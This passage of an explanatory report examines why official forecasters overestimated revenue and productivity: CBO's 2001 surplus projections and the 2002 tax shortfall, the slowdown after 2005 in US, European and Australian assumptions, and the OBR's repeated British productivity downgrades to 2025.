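The conventions behind these figures make the legislative share look larger than many readers would expect. CBO's baseline assumed that annual appropriations would grow only with inflation, so they would fall from 6.3 percent of GDP in 2001 to 5.1 percent in 2011. If Congress had kept them at 6.3 percent of the GDP that CBO projected, CBO would have recorded more than $800 billion of new spending. CBO also did not revise the legislative figures when it changed its first estimates of what laws would cost. It counted $189 billion for the 2008 bank rescue, later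 lowered its estimate to $19 billion, and recorded the difference as a technical change. CBO called the table "only a very rough approximation".

The forecast also influenced the laws. CBO noted in January 2001 that the previous year's election campaigns had included major debates over how to use the surpluses. That month Alan Greenspan told the Senate Budget Committee that surpluses this large would lead the government to buy private assets once it had repaid its debt, and that tax cuts were a better use of the money. President George W. Bush signed the first tax cut in June. If CBO had projected a balanced budget, Congress might well have passed a smaller tax cut.

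CBO's ten-year table doesn't separate economic errors from technical ones, but calculations from 2002 do. In January, when the projected surplus had shrunk by $4.0 trillion, the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (2002), a Washington research group, used CBO's figures to attribute 60 percent of the loss to new laws, 23 percent to a weaker economic forecast and 16 percent to technical changes. By September the loss had reached $5.3 trillion. The Center's *The New Congressional Budget Office Forecast* shows that the technical part had doubled from about $0.7 trillion to $1.5 trillion, while the economic part had slipped from $0.9 trillion to $0.8 trillion. CBO's view of the economy therefore barely changed over those months, but its estimate of tax revenue from that economy fell sharply.

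### Productivity grew faster than CBO assumed

CBO had assumed that trend output per hour in the nonfarm business sector would grow by 2.8 percent a year from 2001 to 2005. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco explained in *Uncertainties in Projecting Federal Budget Surpluses* that this treated most of the acceleration after 1995 as permanent. The assumption looked bold in a recession, but actual growth was even higher, at roughly 3.5 percent a year from 2001 to 2004 and above 4 percent in 2002, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. CBO's forecast was therefore too low by about 0.7 percentage points a year, which on its own should have produced more revenue than CBO expected.

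Output still fell short of CBO's projection because employers cut jobs. Payrolls shrank by about 2.7 million between early 2001 and the summer of 2003, while CBO had assumed hours worked in the sector would grow by 1.2 percent a year. The shortfall in hours outweighed the extra productivity, and by 2004 real GDP was 2 to 3 percent below the projection.

Some of the productivity growth also came from the job cuts. If a firm lays off a tenth of its staff and its sales fall 5 percent, its output per worker rises almost 6 percent, but the Treasury collects less tax on its payroll. The figures for 2001 to 2004 are therefore weak evidence that CBO had set the long-run trend too low, but they rule out slow productivity growth as the reason for the early shortfall.

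Lower output explains only a small part of the revenue shortfall. Excluding the effect of new laws, revenue in 2004 was $308 billion below the January 2001 projection. A GDP shortfall of 2.5 percent would have reduced revenue that year by about $60 billion.

### Why tax receipts fell

Federal receipts fell 6.9 percent, from $1,991 billion in fiscal 2001 to $1,853 billion in 2002. They would have fallen 5.7 percent even without the recent tax cuts, according to the Congressional Budget Office (2002). CBO had projected $2,236 billion for 2002. The White House Office of Management and Budget had estimated $2,221 billion, which was $368 billion too high, according to its *Analytical Perspectives*.

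In August 2002, with the fiscal year nearly over, CBO's *Where Did the Revenues Go?* attributed $75 billion of the shortfall to new laws, $125 billion to the weaker economy and $177 billion to technical factors. "Technical" here means that a given amount of economic activity had produced less tax than expected.

Most of the technical shortfall appeared in the spring, when people file tax returns for the previous year. Employers deduct income and payroll tax from each paycheck, so job losses reduce receipts quickly, but investors and high earners settle much of their tax the following April. Deductions from pay and quarterly payments were only $9 billion lower than CBO's March forecast, while final payments were $41 billion lower and refunds $28 billion higher. The Los Angeles Times (2002) reported in April that analysts thought most of the decline came from taxes on capital gains, stock options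 and bonuses, the same sources that had produced the surprises of the 1990s.

#### Capital gains

A capital gain is the profit from selling an asset, and the owner owes tax only after selling. GDP doesn't include it, because selling an existing share produces nothing new. Tax receipts from capital gains can therefore collapse while output is still growing.

Gains also fall much faster than share prices. If an investor bought shares at $60 and the price falls 20 percent, from $100 to $80, the gain halves from $40 to $20. The investor can also subtract losses from selling other shares from the taxable gain.

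CBO projected that people would realise capital gains of $652 billion in 2001, the same as in 2000, and $619 billion in 2002. Tax returns later showed that gains fell from about $645 billion in 2000 to $350 billion in 2001 and $270 billion in 2002. CBO had expected $129 billion of tax on the 2001 gains, an average rate of about 20 percent. At that rate, the actual gains would have produced about $70 billion of tax. The difference of about $60 billion, most of it due in spring 2002, is about a third of the technical shortfall that CBO identified.

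By March 2002, CBO knew how far the stock market had fallen and had cut its estimate of 2001 capital gains by 23 percent, but the actual decline was about twice as large. Mutual funds' distributions of gains had reportedly fallen by 80 percent, but CBO's economists had reason to expect a smaller fall overall because about half of taxable gains come from assets other than shares, such as real estate.

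#### Stock options and bonuses

Many technology companies paid their staff partly in stock options, the right to buy shares later at a fixed price. When an employee uses an option, tax law usually treats the profit as wages. CBO estimated that in 1999 options produced $50 billion to $100 billion of income and $15 billion to $30 billion of income tax.

CBO nevertheless argued in January 2001 that a fall in option income would hardly affect total receipts, because employers can deduct the same amount from their taxable profits. At the rates of the time, a top earner paid $39.60 in tax on $100 of option income and a profitable employer saved $35, so the Treasury gained less than $5. But an employer with no profits had no tax to save, so the Treasury kept the full $39.60, at least until the firm became profitable and could use the deduction. CBO acknowledged this exception, which probably mattered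 more than usual in 2000, when many of the companies paying in options were young and unprofitable.

Early evidence suggested that option income fell by about half in 2001, compared with the 30 percent decline in CBO's projections. Bonuses also go mostly to people who pay the highest rates, so shifting a dollar from a banker's bonus to a shop assistant's pay lowers income tax without changing total wages.

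Payroll tax revenue was much more stable, partly because Social Security tax doesn't apply to pay above a ceiling, which excludes large bonuses. It rose by $8 billion in 2002, while individual income tax revenue fell by $126 billion on CBO's August estimate.

#### Jobs and wages

Slow wage growth also reduced receipts. CBO had expected wages and salaries to stay at about 48 percent of GDP, but they grew more slowly than the economy after 2000. When companies raise productivity by cutting staff, the gains go first to profits, and companies could shelter a growing share of those profits from tax. A March 2002 stimulus law cut that year's revenue by $43 billion, mostly in corporate tax.

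The weakness in wages appeared in tax payments before the national accounts reflected it. In late 2001 employers were deducting less tax than official wage figures implied, and CBO's economists concluded that the wage figures were too high. The Bureau of Economic Analysis later revised them down to roughly the level CBO had inferred. With better data in 2002, CBO would therefore have classified some of the shortfall as economic rather than technical.

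#### How much each cause contributed

Individual income tax receipts fell by $211 billion, or 21 percent, between fiscal 2000 and 2003. As a share of GDP, they dropped from a record 10.3 percent in 2000 to 7.0 percent in 2004, the lowest in more than 50 years. *Sources of the Growth and Decline in Individual Income Tax Revenues* (Seibert, 2008) uses samples of tax returns to work out the causes. The table gives the results in percentage points of GDP, based on the tax owed for each calendar year.

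| Source of change | 1994–2000 | 2000–04 |
|---|---|---|
| New laws | −0.2 | −1.3 |
| Wages and other taxable personal income relative to GDP | +0.5 | −0.6 |
| Capital gains | +0.7 | −0.6 |
| Other income on tax returns | +0.2 | 0.0 |
| Real income growth moving people into higher tax brackets | +0.8 | −0.3 |
| Distribution of income and other factors | +0.4 | −0.1 |
| Total | +2.4 | −2.9 |

New laws account for a little under half of the fall in revenues. Capital gains and slow growth in taxable income account for most of the rest, in nearly equal shares. The stock market was therefore not the only cause, contrary to the popular view, although some of the wage effect also came from the market because Seibert counted options and bonuses as wages.

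The two columns also show that the contributions of wages and capital gains to the boom's revenue almost completely reversed, while most of the increase in the average tax rate lasted. Nobody could have confidently divided the surge this way in 2001, because detailed tax returns become available only a year or more after the income they describe.

### Why CBO didn't expect the shortfall

CBO's January 2001 outlook included an alternative projection in case of a recession, based on the one in 1990–91. Even after allowing for new laws, actual receipts came in well below that projection. One reason was that wages and profits fell further and for longer than in 1990–91. The other was that the projection included only the effects of a weaker economy. It left out declines in capital gains and top earners' incomes, which happened at the same time and for related reasons.

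The timing of tax payments also made the fall look sharper. People whose income dropped during 2001 had already paid tax at rates that assumed a full year of higher earnings, and they got the excess back in spring 2002. CBO suspected that this combined parts of two years' losses in one.

The economist Dean Baker thought the mistake was more basic. His *Lower Capital Gains Taxes Raise Deficit Projections* (2003) criticised CBO for keeping capital gains tax above its historical share of GDP throughout its ten-year projections. He argued that CBO's own forecast of company profits implied that shares were hugely overvalued. CBO had already said in its 2001 outlook that it did not forecast share prices and assumed that gains would gradually return to their usual relationship with the economy.

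Baker was right about the numbers. CBO projected that capital gains tax would still be about 0.65 percent of GDP in 2011, compared with 0.5 percent in 1994. But CBO's long-run estimate was not far off, since the actual figure for 2004 was 0.6 percent, after a further cut in the tax rate. Its larger mistake was to project a gradual fall over a decade, when the fall took about a year. In its 2001 outlook, CBO also played down the risk because capital gains taxes were a small part of tax receipts. But they supplied about 12 percent of individual income tax in 2000, enough to cause a large error when they halved.

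### State governments

Many US states were hit harder, because they have no equivalent of federal payroll taxes to steady their receipts. Nearly all of them must also balance their budgets, so a forecast that is too high leads to spending cuts or tax rises within months.

California was the most prominent case. It taxes capital gains at the same rates as wages, and a small number of rich residents pay a large part of its income tax. Taxes on capital gains and stock options raised about $17 billion in fiscal 2000–01, almost a quarter of the state's general revenue, and fell by around two-thirds within two years. Total personal income tax receipts fell from about $45 billion to $33 billion in one year.

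In November 2002 the California legislature's non-partisan analyst estimated a budget gap of $21 billion through mid-2004. A month later Governor Gray Davis's administration estimated almost $35 billion. Both figures include spending commitments made during the boom as well as the revenue shortfall, and much of the difference came from assumptions about which spending counted as already committed. Voters removed Davis from office in October 2003, with the budget among their main complaints.

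*States' Revenue Estimating* (2011), by the Pew Center on the States and the Rockefeller Institute of Government, compared states' forecasts with outcomes from 1987 to 2009. In the revenue downturn of 1990 to 1992, about a quarter of state forecasts were too high by 5 percent or more. That share rose to about 45 percent in the downturn after 2001 and about 70 percent in 2009. The growing errors fit the explanation above, because states had come to depend more on income taxes paid by high earners. They don't show that forecasters were becoming less skilled, since the recession of 2008–09 was also much deeper than the earlier two. California later responded to the volatility with a budget rule that has required it, since 2014, to save part of any unusually large capital gains revenue.

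### The shortfall compared with CBO's usual errors

From 1983 to 2024, CBO's spring projections of revenue for the fiscal year starting a few months later were off by about 6 percent on average, whether too high or too low. These errors exclude the estimated effects of later laws (Congressional Budget Office 2026). Measured in roughly the same way, the January 2001 projection for fiscal 2002 was too high by $308 billion, or 17 percent of actual revenue, almost three times the average.

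The typical forecast error is 3 percent for payroll taxes, 8 percent for individual income tax and 18 percent for corporate income tax. In 2009, CBO projected more than twice as much corporate tax as the Treasury collected. Taxes on ordinary pay are the easiest to forecast, and errors are larger for taxes that depend more on profits and asset prices.

Revenue projections can also be wrong when the economy does well. CBO's June 2024 projection of 2025 revenue was $334 billion too low, again about 6 percent. New tariffs account for much of the gap, but without customs duties the projection was still $216 billion too low. CBO thinks rising asset values probably contributed, as the S&P 500 share index was 30 percent higher at the end of the fiscal year than when CBO prepared the forecast.

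CBO's evaluations found that its one-year revenue projections were too high about as often as too low, with an average overestimate of about 1 percent. Projections about six years ahead were too high by around 5 percent on average. CBO explained these overestimates mainly by the difficulty of predicting recessions. A recession can suddenly cut revenue by far more than an ordinary good year adds, so a forecaster who expects steady growth will overestimate revenue on average even if most years turn out slightly better than forecast.

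Revenue errors of this kind can shrink when the economy recovers. Individual income tax receipts rose 47 percent between 2003 and 2007 as wages, profits and share prices rose again. A productivity error compounds instead. In its first year it would be too small to detect within the usual 6 percent revenue error, but after ten years no economic recovery will close the gap.

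## The slowdown of 2005 to 2019 in the United States, Europe and Australia

US productivity growth fell by almost half around 2005. Output per hour across the whole economy grew by 2.48 percent a year from 1995 to 2005 and by 1.36 percent a year from 2005 to 2024, according to the Social Security Administration's *The Long-Range Economic Assumptions for the 2026 Trustees Report* (2026). The later rate is close to the 1.28 percent a year of 1973 to 1995. Forecasters had raised their assumptions in the years before 2005, and most didn't treat the slowdown as lasting until several years after the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009.

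### Dating the slowdown

Forecasts of productivity growth depend partly on when the forecaster thinks the slowdown began. If the financial crisis caused it, productivity growth might recover along with the economy, but if it started earlier, the end of the recession would not bring back the growth rates of the boom.

In *Productivity and Potential Output before, during, and after the Great Recession* (2012), John Fernald, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, found that growth in both labour productivity and TFP had slowed after the early to mid-2000s, before the Great Recession. During the recession, productivity behaved much as it had in earlier deep recessions, with firms keeping workers and machines they didn't fully use. Firms were soon using them normally again, but productivity growth returned only to the weak pace of the mid-2000s.

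In the 2014 version of the paper, Fernald traced the slowdown to industries that make information technology or use a lot of it. Industry and state data counted against explanations based on the housing bubble or finance. He concluded that IT had raised growth for nearly a decade and that trend growth had since fallen close to its 1973 to 1995 pace. By 2013 output was far below its pre-recession trend. He attributed about three-quarters of the gap to lower potential output, which meant the economy had less room to recover than CBO thought.

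The economist Brad DeLong used the same calculations to argue that the break came with the recession. DeLong (2014) pointed out that Fernald's series for potential output grew by 3.2 percent a year from early 2003 to the end of 2007, then by only 1.45 percent. But potential output also depends on hours and capital, so it can keep growing quickly for a while after productivity slows. DeLong's first period also includes some of the last fast years for productivity. Economy-wide productivity grew by 3.1 percent in 2003 and 3.0 percent in 2004, then by about 2.0 percent in 2005, according to the figures available in 2006.

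Some of the best evidence for the earlier date was written before the recession began. The Technical Panel on Assumptions and Methods (2007), outside experts who reviewed Social Security's projections, reported a sharp slowdown between mid-2004 and mid-2007. It estimated trend growth at 1.4 percent in 1995, 2.3 percent in 2002 and about 1.8 percent in 2007. The panel attributed the boom to a burst of computer investment, delayed gains as firms learned to use the new equipment, and pressure on companies to cut payrolls after 2001. It judged these to be one-time factors "unlikely to recur". The latest part of any estimated trend is the least reliable, so the panel could have been wrong, but its report shows that the slowdown was visible by 2007.

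### CBO's falling estimates of potential output

CBO at first expected productivity to recover. In early 2009 it projected that potential output per member of the labour force would grow by 1.4 percent a year to 2014 and then by 1.9 percent a year from 2015 to 2019, faster than in any period since 1973. It projected steady TFP growth of 1.3 percent a year, so the acceleration depended on investment picking up again. In its summer 2011 update, CBO estimated that the recession's lasting effects would reduce potential output by about 2 percent in 2017 to 2021, and it lowered its projection of TFP growth only slightly.

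CBO later made larger cuts to its projections. In *Economic Growth Is Projected to Be Solid in the Near Term* (2014), it reported that it had lowered its projection of potential output in 2023 by about 1.5 percent in a single year, partly because potential output appeared to have grown more slowly over the previous five years than it had thought. *Revisions to CBO's Projection of Potential Output Since 2007*, published the same month, reported that the February 2014 projection for 2017 was 7.3 percent below the January 2007 projection.

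Tuttle (2014), in *Is Recession Damage Permanent?*, put the loss at $1.5 trillion of output. If the Treasury collects about 17.5 percent of GDP in tax, that is roughly $260 billion of lost revenue in one year. Tuttle quoted Barry Bosworth, an economist at the Brookings Institution, as saying that forecasters had always assumed the economy would "gain back what was lost in a recession".

CBO later cut its projection again. Brookings' *The Bad News in the CBO Report* put the total reduction for 2017 at about 9 percent and explained that CBO had expected productivity to recover with the economy, but it hadn't. CBO's economists weren't sure why. They suggested that workers and firms had been slower to adopt new skills and technologies, that research spending had fallen, or that innovation in IT had slowed. About half of the 9 percent came from reassessing trends that began before the recession.

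Those trends include an ageing workforce as well as productivity, so productivity must account for less than half unless the recession also damaged it. *CBO Keeps Revising Down Potential GDP* (2015), from the Center for Economic and Policy Research in Washington, reports that in 2005 CBO expected potential output in the nonfarm business sector to grow by 3.43 percent a year from 2000 to 2015. By 2015 CBO had cut its estimate for the same years to 2.45 percent, which by a rough calculation leaves the sector's potential output 13 percent smaller at the end of the period.

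| Nonfarm business, 2000–2015, percent a year | CBO in 2005 | CBO in 2015 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential output growth | 3.43 | 2.45 | −0.98 |
| of which TFP | 1.50 | 1.33 | −0.17 |
| of which hours and capital | 1.93 | 1.12 | −0.81 |

TFP accounts directly for about a sixth of the revision, or about a quarter if we include the investment that slower TFP growth discourages. The rest reflects fewer hours of work and less investment than CBO had expected. These figures may understate CBO's error on TFP after 2005, because the 15 years include the early 2000s, when TFP grew quickly. If the whole revision to TFP fell on the last ten years, TFP growth in that decade was about a quarter of a point a year lower than CBO had expected in 2005.

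### The Social Security Trustees' assumption

Social Security's Trustees project the programme's finances over 75 years, so they need a productivity assumption for a much longer period. The Trustees are three cabinet secretaries, the Social Security Commissioner and two independent members. They assume a growth rate for output per hour in the whole economy, which grows more slowly than output per hour in nonfarm business. The difference arises because statisticians measure the output of government and non-profit bodies mainly by what it costs to produce, so measured productivity there hardly grows.

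The Trustees make low, intermediate and high assumptions, and the table shows the intermediate one in percent a year.

| Trustees' report | Assumption | What the Trustees did | Advice from a technical panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 1.5 | – | – |
| 2002 | 1.6 | Raised it, citing rapid growth in 1995–2000 | Raise to 1.7 (2003 panel) |
| 2006 | 1.7 | Raised it, citing recent strong growth | Keep 1.7 (2007 panel) |
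| 2015 | 1.68 | – | Keep 1.68 (2015 panel) |
| 2019 | 1.63 | Lower than in 2015 | Lower to 1.55 (2019 panel) |
| 2026 | 1.63 | Kept it | – |

The first increase, in the Social Security Trustees' *2002 OASDI Trustees Report* (2002), came two years after the end of the period that the Trustees cited as evidence. (OASDI stands for Old-Age, Survivors, and Disability Insurance.) The second, to 1.7 percent in the *2006 OASDI Trustees Report* (2006), came after productivity growth had begun to slow. Growth had averaged 1.6 percent over the last four complete business cycles, from 1966 to 2000, but the Trustees chose a higher figure because of the strong years since.

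Critics at the time complained that the assumption was too low. In May 2006 the Center for Economic and Policy Research (2006) objected that the Trustees still expected much slower growth than most other forecasters. The 2007 panel had identified the slowdown but advised keeping 1.7 percent, which it described as a little above the average since 1965. It treated the slowdown only as a reason not to raise the assumption.

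The table averages the year-by-year projections in the two reports over the last two complete business cycles to show how large the errors became. The last column uses the data published in 2026.

| Period | Projected in 2002 | Projected in 2006 | Outturn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001–07 | 2.0 | – | 2.18 |
| 2007–19 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 1.20 |

The 2006 projection of growth in output per hour was too high by about 0.6 percentage points a year from 2007 to 2019, which adds up to about 7 percent over the twelve years. The 2002 projection was too low for the first six years and too high by 0.4 points a year after that. The 2006 projection was based on four more years of data but was less accurate for the same period, because productivity grew unusually fast in those four years.

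The Trustees have changed their assumption very little since. In the *2020 OASDI Trustees Report* (2020), the latest complete cycle ended in 2007, and average growth since 1969 was 1.74 percent. Adding the 2007 to 2019 cycle lowered the average to 1.60 percent, but the Trustees kept their assumption of 1.63 percent. In 2023 they lowered the level of productivity, reducing potential GDP by about 3 percent for 2026 and every year after, but left long-run growth unchanged, according to a Congressional Research Service paper that InsuranceNewsNet republished. They thus treated some output as permanently lost without assuming slower future growth.

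The actuaries get 1.63 percent by assuming that productivity grows 2.00 percent a year in nonfarm business and farming and not at all in government and non-profits. Nonfarm business and farming make up about 81.7 percent of the economy, excluding the imputed rent of homeowners, and 2.00 × 0.817 gives 1.63. Nonfarm business productivity grew by 1.88 percent a year over the six complete cycles from 1969 to 2019, and by 2.03 percent over the 65 years to 2024. Using 1.88 instead of 2.00 would give about 1.54 percent for the whole economy, almost exactly what the 2019 panel recommended, so the panel's disagreement with the Trustees is about as large as the effect of choosing one historical average over another.

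The actuaries also considered explanations for the slow growth after 2007. Claudio Borio and colleagues at the Bank for International Settlements argued that credit booms draw workers into less productive industries, and that a financial crisis makes the damage last. If so, the slowdown would be long but not permanent. Fernald's evidence counts against this as the main cause in the United States, since the slowdown began before the crisis and was concentrated in industries tied to IT. Robert Gordon thought innovation had become less powerful, which implies that slow growth will continue. Erik Brynjolfsson and his co-authors expected growth to rebound once firms had finished the investment and reorganisation that new technology requires.

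The Social Security Administration found the future rate of innovation too hard to predict, so it relied on the long-term average. It noted that a temporary boost to productivity from AI would help lift growth from its recent pace to the faster rate the Trustees already assume. By comparison, CBO projected in March 2025 that economy-wide productivity would grow by 1.32 percent a year from 2035 to 2055, while the White House budget office assumed 2.41 percent for 2035.

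### The European Commission's common rate

Every three years, the European Commission and national officials project the cost of pensions, health care and long-term care in the Ageing Report. They assume that TFP growth in every member state eventually converges on the same rate, although poorer countries grow faster for a time as they catch up.

The common rate determines long-run growth in output per hour. In the long run, capital per hour grows as fast as output per hour, so the growth-accounting identity simplifies to:

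labour productivity growth = TFP growth ÷ (1 − capital's share)

In its 2009 report, the Commission assumed long-run TFP growth of 1.1 percent, which implies labour productivity growth of 1.7 percent with its capital share of 0.35. In 2012 it lowered the TFP assumption to 1.0 percent, which implies labour productivity growth of 1.5 percent, and kept it there for the next three reports. In 2024 it lowered the TFP assumption to 0.8 percent, which implies 1.2 percent. After 40 years, output per hour would be about 18 percent lower with growth of 1.2 percent than with growth of 1.7 percent.

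From 2015 the Commission's reports included a scenario in which TFP growth converged on the lower rate of 0.8 percent, which the Commission presented as a risk to the main projection. In 2024 this scenario became the main projection.

Critics objected most to applying the common rate to countries where TFP had barely grown for years. In 2018, economists at the International Monetary Fund wrote that the official productivity and employment assumptions behind Italy's pension projections were too optimistic. Italy's TFP had hardly grown since the late 1990s, so converging on 1 percent required a large improvement, with no sign of one in recent data. Italian pensions, like Social Security, take up a larger share of GDP if the economy grows more slowly than expected.

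The argument for a common rate is that technology spreads between countries, so differences in TFP growth shouldn't last forever. That is reasonable over 50 years, but it doesn't show how soon a slow country will start to catch up, or that the common rate will match a past average.

### Australia's change of average

Australia's Treasury has lowered its long-run assumption for productivity growth several times. Its Intergenerational Reports, which look 40 years ahead, assumed 1.75 percent a year in 2002 and 2007, 1.6 percent in 2010 and 1.5 percent in 2015 and 2021. The 2023 report used 1.2 percent, which the Treasury had adopted in the October 2022 budget.

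Australia's Treasury lowered its assumption for annual productivity growth from 1.5 percent, roughly the average of the previous 30 years, to 1.2 percent, roughly the average of the previous 20. The shorter period leaves out most of the 1990s, when productivity grew unusually fast after a series of economic reforms. The Treasury concluded that it shouldn't count on a repeat. Growth in the decade to 2020 had averaged about 1.1 percent, the slowest in 60 years. Over 40 years, the lower assumption reduces projected output per hour by about 11 percent.

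The Treasury still assumed productivity growth of 1.2 percent in its March 2025 budget. That August the Reserve Bank of Australia lowered its own medium-term assumption from 1.0 to 0.7 percent. The Reserve Bank has more reason to follow recent data, because it needs to know how fast the economy can grow over the next few years without raising inflation, but the gap suggests that the Treasury still assumes some recovery.

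### A return to an old average

All of these forecasters expected growth to return to its historical average. They lowered their assumptions only as the slow years accumulated, and the changes were small compared with the slowdown. Growth in US output per hour fell by 1.0 percentage point between the 2001 to 2007 and 2007 to 2019 cycles, while the Trustees lowered their assumption by less than a tenth of a point. Britain's OBR also repeatedly forecast a recovery that did not happen.

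The United States since 2019 is the main exception. The *2026 OASDI Trustees Report* (2026) estimates productivity growth of 1.80 percent a year from 2019 to 2025, above the Trustees' long-run assumption and well above the 1.20 percent of the previous cycle. The 1.55 percent that the 2019 panel recommended would have been further off than the Trustees' assumption. But six years that include a pandemic are a weak test. Productivity rose sharply in 2020, when the pandemic changed who was working and what people bought, fell in 2022, and returned to more normal growth in 2023 and 2024.

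## Britain's forecasts of a productivity recovery, 2010 to 2025

The OBR took over Britain's official forecasts from the Treasury in 2010, soon after the financial crisis. It assumed that growth in output per hour would return to about 2.2 percent a year, its average in the decade before the crisis. Growth stayed far below that, and the OBR lowered its assumption several times over the next fifteen years. In March 2025, the OBR acknowledged in *Alternative scenarios for trend productivity* that its forecasts had been too optimistic.

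The table gives the growth rate the OBR expected towards the end of its five-year forecast at each main revision. The last column uses the data the OBR had in November 2025. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) has since revised those figures upwards, for reasons discussed at the end of this section.

| Forecast | Medium-term assumption, percent a year | Basis | Growth measured afterwards, percent a year |
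|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | About 2.2 | Return to the pre-crisis average | 0.6 (2010–19) |
| November 2017 | 1.2 | More weight on the years since 2008 | 0.4 (2020–24) |
| March 2020 | 0.1 points lower | Continued weak growth and Brexit | 0.4 (2020–24) |
| March 2025 | 1.3 | Roughly halfway between the averages before and after the crisis | – |
| November 2025 | 1.0 | Less hope of a rebound | – |

Christensen and Thwaites (2025) traced these revisions in *Trend setters* for the Resolution Foundation, a London think tank that studies living standards. The largest came in November 2017, when the OBR cut expected productivity growth in the final year of its forecast by 0.6 percentage points, from about 1.8 percent. It made no comparable change for eight years, and its March 2025 assumption was slightly higher than that of November 2017.

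The 2017 cut applied only to the medium term. In its long-term projections the following year, the OBR still expected growth to recover to 2.0 percent a year, but only from 2030–31 onwards, according to *Productivity*, a collection of its past analyses.

### A chart of successive forecasts

Economists often present this record in a single chart of the level of output per hour over time. The Institute for Fiscal Studies (IFS), a London research institute, published one in March 2025 as *OBR successive forecasts for productivity growth and out-turn* (2025), and Christensen and Thwaites drew a similar one. Actual productivity climbs steadily until 2008 and is then almost flat. Each OBR forecast has its own line, which starts from the level of productivity when the OBR made the forecast and slopes upwards. Later forecasts start at nearly the same height and again rise above the line for actual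 productivity.

If a forecaster assumes growth of 2.2 percent from the first year and actual growth is 0.6 percent, the forecast level is about 8 percent too high after five years. The OBR's errors were generally smaller because it expected growth to pick up gradually. In March 2025, for example, its forecast reached 1.25 percent in the final year but averaged 1.0 percent. Still, the errors accumulated. According to the Resolution Foundation's *Macro Outlook Q3 2026* (2026), output per hour in the second quarter of 2026, on the old measure of hours, was around 5 percent below the level implied by the OBR's last forecast before the pandemic. The foundation put the lost output at about £150 billion a year.

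The chart makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The OBR published around thirty forecasts between 2010 and 2025, but they overlap and cover only three separate five-year periods. The forecast lines also became less steep after 2017, which is easy to overlook when they are all drawn in the same colour.

Because the OBR expected growth to pick up gradually, its forecasts for the next year depended mostly on recent data, and its forecasts for later years depended on the expected recovery. The results for 2024–25 fit this pattern. According to the OBR's *Forecast evaluation report* (2026), its March 2024 forecast underestimated real GDP growth for that year, and its forecast from a year earlier overestimated it. This is only one year's evidence, and the energy price shock of 2022 affected both forecasts.

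The timing of the assumed recovery mattered because the government's main borrowing rule in 2025 was to balance the current budget (revenue minus day-to-day spending) in 2029–30. That was the fifth year of the March 2025 forecast, when the recovery had the largest effect on revenue.

### Which average growth should return to

In *The Missing Link*, written for the National Institute of Economic and Social Research (NIESR), Jagjit Chadha blames the forecast errors on the OBR's assumption that productivity growth would return to its old average. He thinks the errors also harmed policy. When growth disappointed, chancellors tightened their budgets to hit debt targets, often by holding back public investment, which he believes would have done the most to raise productivity. Net public investment has averaged only about 1 percent of GDP this century. He suggests leaving it out of the debt target,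 and he wants the OBR to give more weight to the long-run effects of public spending on the economy's capacity, which might require new legislation.

Chadha's diagnosis of the forecasts is easier to accept than his account of the damage they did. If growth is slow and the debt target is fixed, a government eventually has to tighten fiscal policy, even if its forecaster predicted the slow growth accurately. A pessimistic forecast in 2010 would have called for more tightening at the start. The OBR's optimism delayed the bad news and spread it out over time. That may have encouraged cuts to investment, because projects are easier to postpone than pensions or salaries, but a chancellor with an accurate forecast could have made the same choice.

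In the outlook that accompanied its briefing paper *Forecasting productivity* (2025), the OBR wrote that the path of productivity growth sometimes changes from one era to the next, and that within an era, growth usually returns partway to its path after a sudden rise or fall. On this view, it was reasonable to forecast some return to average growth, but the mistake was to use the average of an era that had ended. The OBR added that eras are easier to identify in hindsight.

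The average growth rate before the slowdown depends on which years a forecaster includes. Martin (2026) measured the trend over several complete business cycles, such as 1976 to 2006, and put it at 1.9 to 2.1 percent a year, a little below the usual estimates. Many economists had used shorter periods only because the data didn't go back further. A forecast of 2.2 percent would therefore have been slightly too high even if the old trend had continued. But this explains only a few tenths of a point of the error, since Martin still finds that annual growth slowed by about 1.5 percentage points.

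By 2025 the OBR had moved to an assumption between the growth rates of the decades before and after the crisis. Christensen and Thwaites calculate that growth averaged 2.2 percent in the earlier decade and 0.5 percent in the later one. Equal weights give about 1.4 percent, close to the OBR's assumption in March 2025. A weight of 70 percent on the later decade gives 1.0 percent (0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 2.2), the rate the OBR chose that November. Each year without a recovery is a reason to put less weight on the earlier decade, but the data don't determine how much less.

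### The argument over a downgrade in 2025

By the autumn of 2025 many economists expected the OBR to lower its productivity assumption in time for the November Budget. The Resolution Foundation supported a cut, although its own analysis of the latest data was encouraging. Official figures showed output per hour falling by 0.5 percent in the year to the second quarter of 2025, because measured hours had risen by 1.9 percent and GDP by only 1.4 percent. Christensen and Thwaites thought the hours figures were wrong, because the Labour Force Survey behind them had for years used a small and biased sample. Using tax records to count workers, they estimated that productivity had risen by 1.6 percent.

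They still wanted a downgrade. The survey's latest count of workers looked about right, so if productivity had grown faster than reported in the past year, it must have grown more slowly before that, leaving total growth since the pandemic unchanged. Excluding the pandemic, productivity growth had also not averaged more than 1 percent over any five-year period since 2008. They thought the case rested on this long record and that the OBR should have acted sooner. They recommended that it review the assumption every year and publish its conclusions before starting work on the detailed forecast.

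The Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a centre-left think tank, argued in *Navigating in the fog* that cutting the OBR's productivity forecast would be premature. Recent data, apart from a provisional estimate for the latest quarter, matched the OBR's March forecast. The Bank of England had just raised its own forecast, which IPPR calculated was only about 0.1 points below the OBR's after adjusting for hours. IPPR also noted that, before the pandemic, the ONS typically revised its first estimate of a year's productivity growth by around 0.6 points, up or down, within three years. It warned that the government might raise taxes or cut spending because of a number that could soon change.

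Pantheon Macroeconomics, a forecasting firm, took a similar view. City AM's *OBR risks being ‘unreasonably pessimistic’ as Reeves set to be given leeway* quotes the firm's analysts as saying it would be too gloomy to assume near-stagnation forever. They cited strong business investment, the potential of AI, and an estimate of 2.1 percent productivity growth based on payroll tax data. Their criticism applies more to a forecast of about 0.5 percent, the average since the crisis, than to the 1.0 percent that the OBR adopted.

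IPPR's comparison with the Bank is the weakest part of its case. Christensen and Thwaites described the OBR's assumption as much higher than that of most other forecasters, including the Bank, and IPPR itself warned that the two institutions' figures were hard to compare. IPPR's point about revisions was stronger, and the ONS proved it right within a year. But uncertain data are a poor reason for keeping an old forecast. The OBR had gone eight years without a major cut, and the data had been uncertain throughout.

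### Why the OBR cut its forecast

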